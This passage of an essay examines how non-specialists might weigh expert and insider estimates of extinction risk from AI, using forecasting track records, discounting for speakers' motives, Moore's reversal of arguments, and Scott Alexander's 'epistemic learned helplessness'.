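In September 2026 several insiders gave estimates of the risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of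 control very soon. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at at least 10%. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more willing to take part. The interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but they can't show how common the worry is.

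A non-specialist may not need to decide which of these people is right. A reader commenting on Hanania's post argues that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policies. Another commenter points out that some low forecasts may already assume that governments will step in. If so, those forecasts are not a reason for governments to do nothing.

### Who has predicted AI progress better

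Forecasters do have a short record on AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and experts on various dangers predicted future events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Kestin and Soares note that this was more than a decade ahead of an earlier forecast on the website Metaculus.

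Both groups thought the result unlikely, but the experts were less wrong, by a factor of about 3.7. The same tournament asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%. A reader who trusted the two groups equally would get an average of about 1.7%. If she then trusted the experts 3.7 times as much as the superforecasters, her average would rise to about 2.4%.

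Even that small rise may be too much, because it relies on a single question. The record is also mostly about what AI can do, and someone who is good at predicting that may be no better at predicting whether AI would kill anybody. The record does weaken one reason for preferring the superforecasters, the expectation that their general skill would carry over to AI.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi is sceptical of experts in general, citing evidence that their judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that they are prone to much the same biases as novices. If that holds for AI extinction risk, non-specialists have a reason to trust the experts less, but they have no better reason to trust their own guesses.

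The Forecasting Research Institute's newer work should make it possible to score more forecasts, provided that people read the questions carefully. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the institute's panel of AI experts, describes a correction. The institute had reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most resembled the "rapid" scenario. An expert could make that prediction while being sure that the 23% would be wrong about which scenario fit best.

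Forecasters can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict it soon. Others thought that if companies restrained themselves, governments would have less need to act. A non-specialist will eventually be able to see for herself which group was right about the restrictions.

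### Suspicion of motives

Experts on both sides have something to gain. An executive who says that AI could end the world also implies that the company's product is very powerful, and may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. One who says that AI is safe may hope to avoid rules altogether and to keep customers and investors calm. AI safety organisations raise money more easily when people are frightened. LeCun spent years as chief AI scientist at Meta, which has a lot to lose from limits on AI.

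Interests affect what experts say. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who learns that the manufacturer paid for a favourable report should trust it less. The drug may still work, but finding out requires examining the trial.

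How much less she should trust a warning depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger weren't real. Suppose she again starts at 5%:

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Her probability after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 75% | 6% |
| Would warn in any case | 100% | 100% | 5% |
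| Gains from reassurance | 40% | 5% | 30% |

Suppose a reader puts the probability of extinction from AI at 5% (an invented figure), then hears a warning from someone who gains by raising alarm. The speaker's interest can make the warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety. The reader would have reason to go below 5% only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. Similarly, a reassurance from someone who gains by reassuring people can be worthless as evidence of safety, but the speaker's interest doesn't turn it into evidence of danger.

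It is hard to tell which way people's interests bias what they say about AI risk. Coxon says his warning is "not a marketing stunt", and that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate their worry. But this is one former employee's account, and people who resign in protest have an interest in believing they were right to leave. Nanda told Palisade that he would quit if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. That may be true, but he also has an interest in believing that his work does so. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

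Motives matter less when other people can check the claim. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Hanania's post to advertise its job vacancies, and Hanania asks applicants to mention his name so that he gets the credit. A reader might therefore discount his opinions, but she can look up the survey figures he quotes. Similarly, someone who ignores everything that AI executives say still has to deal with the four links and with AI Impacts' surveys. Those surveys probably include too few company researchers for marketing to explain the 10% median.

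### Being surer that the conclusion is false

Some people refuse to accept an argument's conclusion even though they can't find a fault in any of its premises. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known defence of doing this. Sceptics had argued from general principles about knowledge that nobody can know that there is a pencil in front of them. Moore replied that he was more certain of the pencil than of any of the principles. He therefore reversed the argument and concluded that, because he knew the pencil was there, at least one of the principles was false.

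The reversal is logically respectable. If an argument is valid, then:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(all the premises are true)

A reader might give extinction a 1% chance, yet give each of the four premises of a valid argument for it an 80% chance, assuming the earlier premises are true. These estimates are inconsistent, because the premises then have a 41% chance of all being true, and extinction must be at least that likely. She can resolve this by raising the 1% or by lowering her estimate for at least one premise. She may reasonably trust her judgement of the conclusion more than her judgement of the premises.

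A non-specialist may reject an argument for extinction because she is more certain that humanity will survive than that the argument's premises are true. Whether she should depends on where her certainty comes from. G. E. Moore rejected skepticism this way, but he could see the pencil he was certain existed. Nobody can see that humanity will survive, so her confidence has to come from evidence such as the failure of past prophecies or the difficulty of killing everyone. If she is confident only because extinction sounds absurd, she may just be showing belief bias. Moore's method also works much better against the claim that AI will cause extinction than against the claim that it could, because to reject the second claim she would have to be almost certain that the chance is negligible.

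The method goes wrong when the absurd-sounding conclusion is true. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, concluded that doctors were carrying something deadly from corpses to women in childbirth, and made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths in his clinic fell from about 18% of patients in April to about 2% in June. His reasoning didn't fit other doctors' theories of disease, and many were more confident that his conclusion was wrong than that his reasoning was right. Women kept dying in hospitals that ignored him. The profession eventually corrected its mistake, but people may not get the chance to do so if they wrongly dismiss an argument about extinction.

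### Refusing to be persuaded

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends a different kind of refusal in his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets, then by a rebuttal, then by a reply to the rebuttal, and so on. He concluded that finding an argument on this subject convincing was no evidence that it was true, because he would believe whatever he had read last. He thought he did better to keep his earlier opinion or follow the experts.

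Alexander's reasoning depends on how well a person can tell good arguments from bad ones:

weight of being convinced = P(convinced, if the argument is right) ÷ P(convinced, if it is wrong)

Someone who would find 60% of the right arguments convincing and 60% of the wrong ones has a weight of 1, so finding an argument convincing shouldn't change her mind. If the figures are 80% and 40%, her weight is 2, and being convinced should raise her probability from 5% to about 9.5%. Few people know their own figures for arguments about AI. The readers in AI Impacts' experiment rated a text about music among the more compelling arguments for a threat to humanity, which gives them some reason to suspect that their weight is close to 1.

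Moore's reversal requires confidence that the conclusion is false. Alexander's policy requires only doubt about one's own judgement, so it can't justify being sure that AI is safe, and it leaves open what to believe instead. A reader who falls back on common sense may end up with an estimate of the risk near zero, but one who falls back on the AI researchers in the latest survey ends up near 10%. Alexander himself takes the danger seriously and co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario.

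The policy protects people from cults, frauds and clever cranks, who all rely on arguments their victims can't answer. But someone who follows it will be late to accept an unusual argument that is right, and may never accept it if experts stay divided. Suppose she meets a hundred arguments for startling dangers, can't fault any of them, and two are right. If she rejects them all, she is correct 98 times, but the two she wrongly rejected could matter more than the rest put together. Alexander accepts that some people need to take strange arguments seriously and test them. Someone who doesn't trust herself to do that can still support independent tests of AI systems, and decide in advance which results would change her mind.
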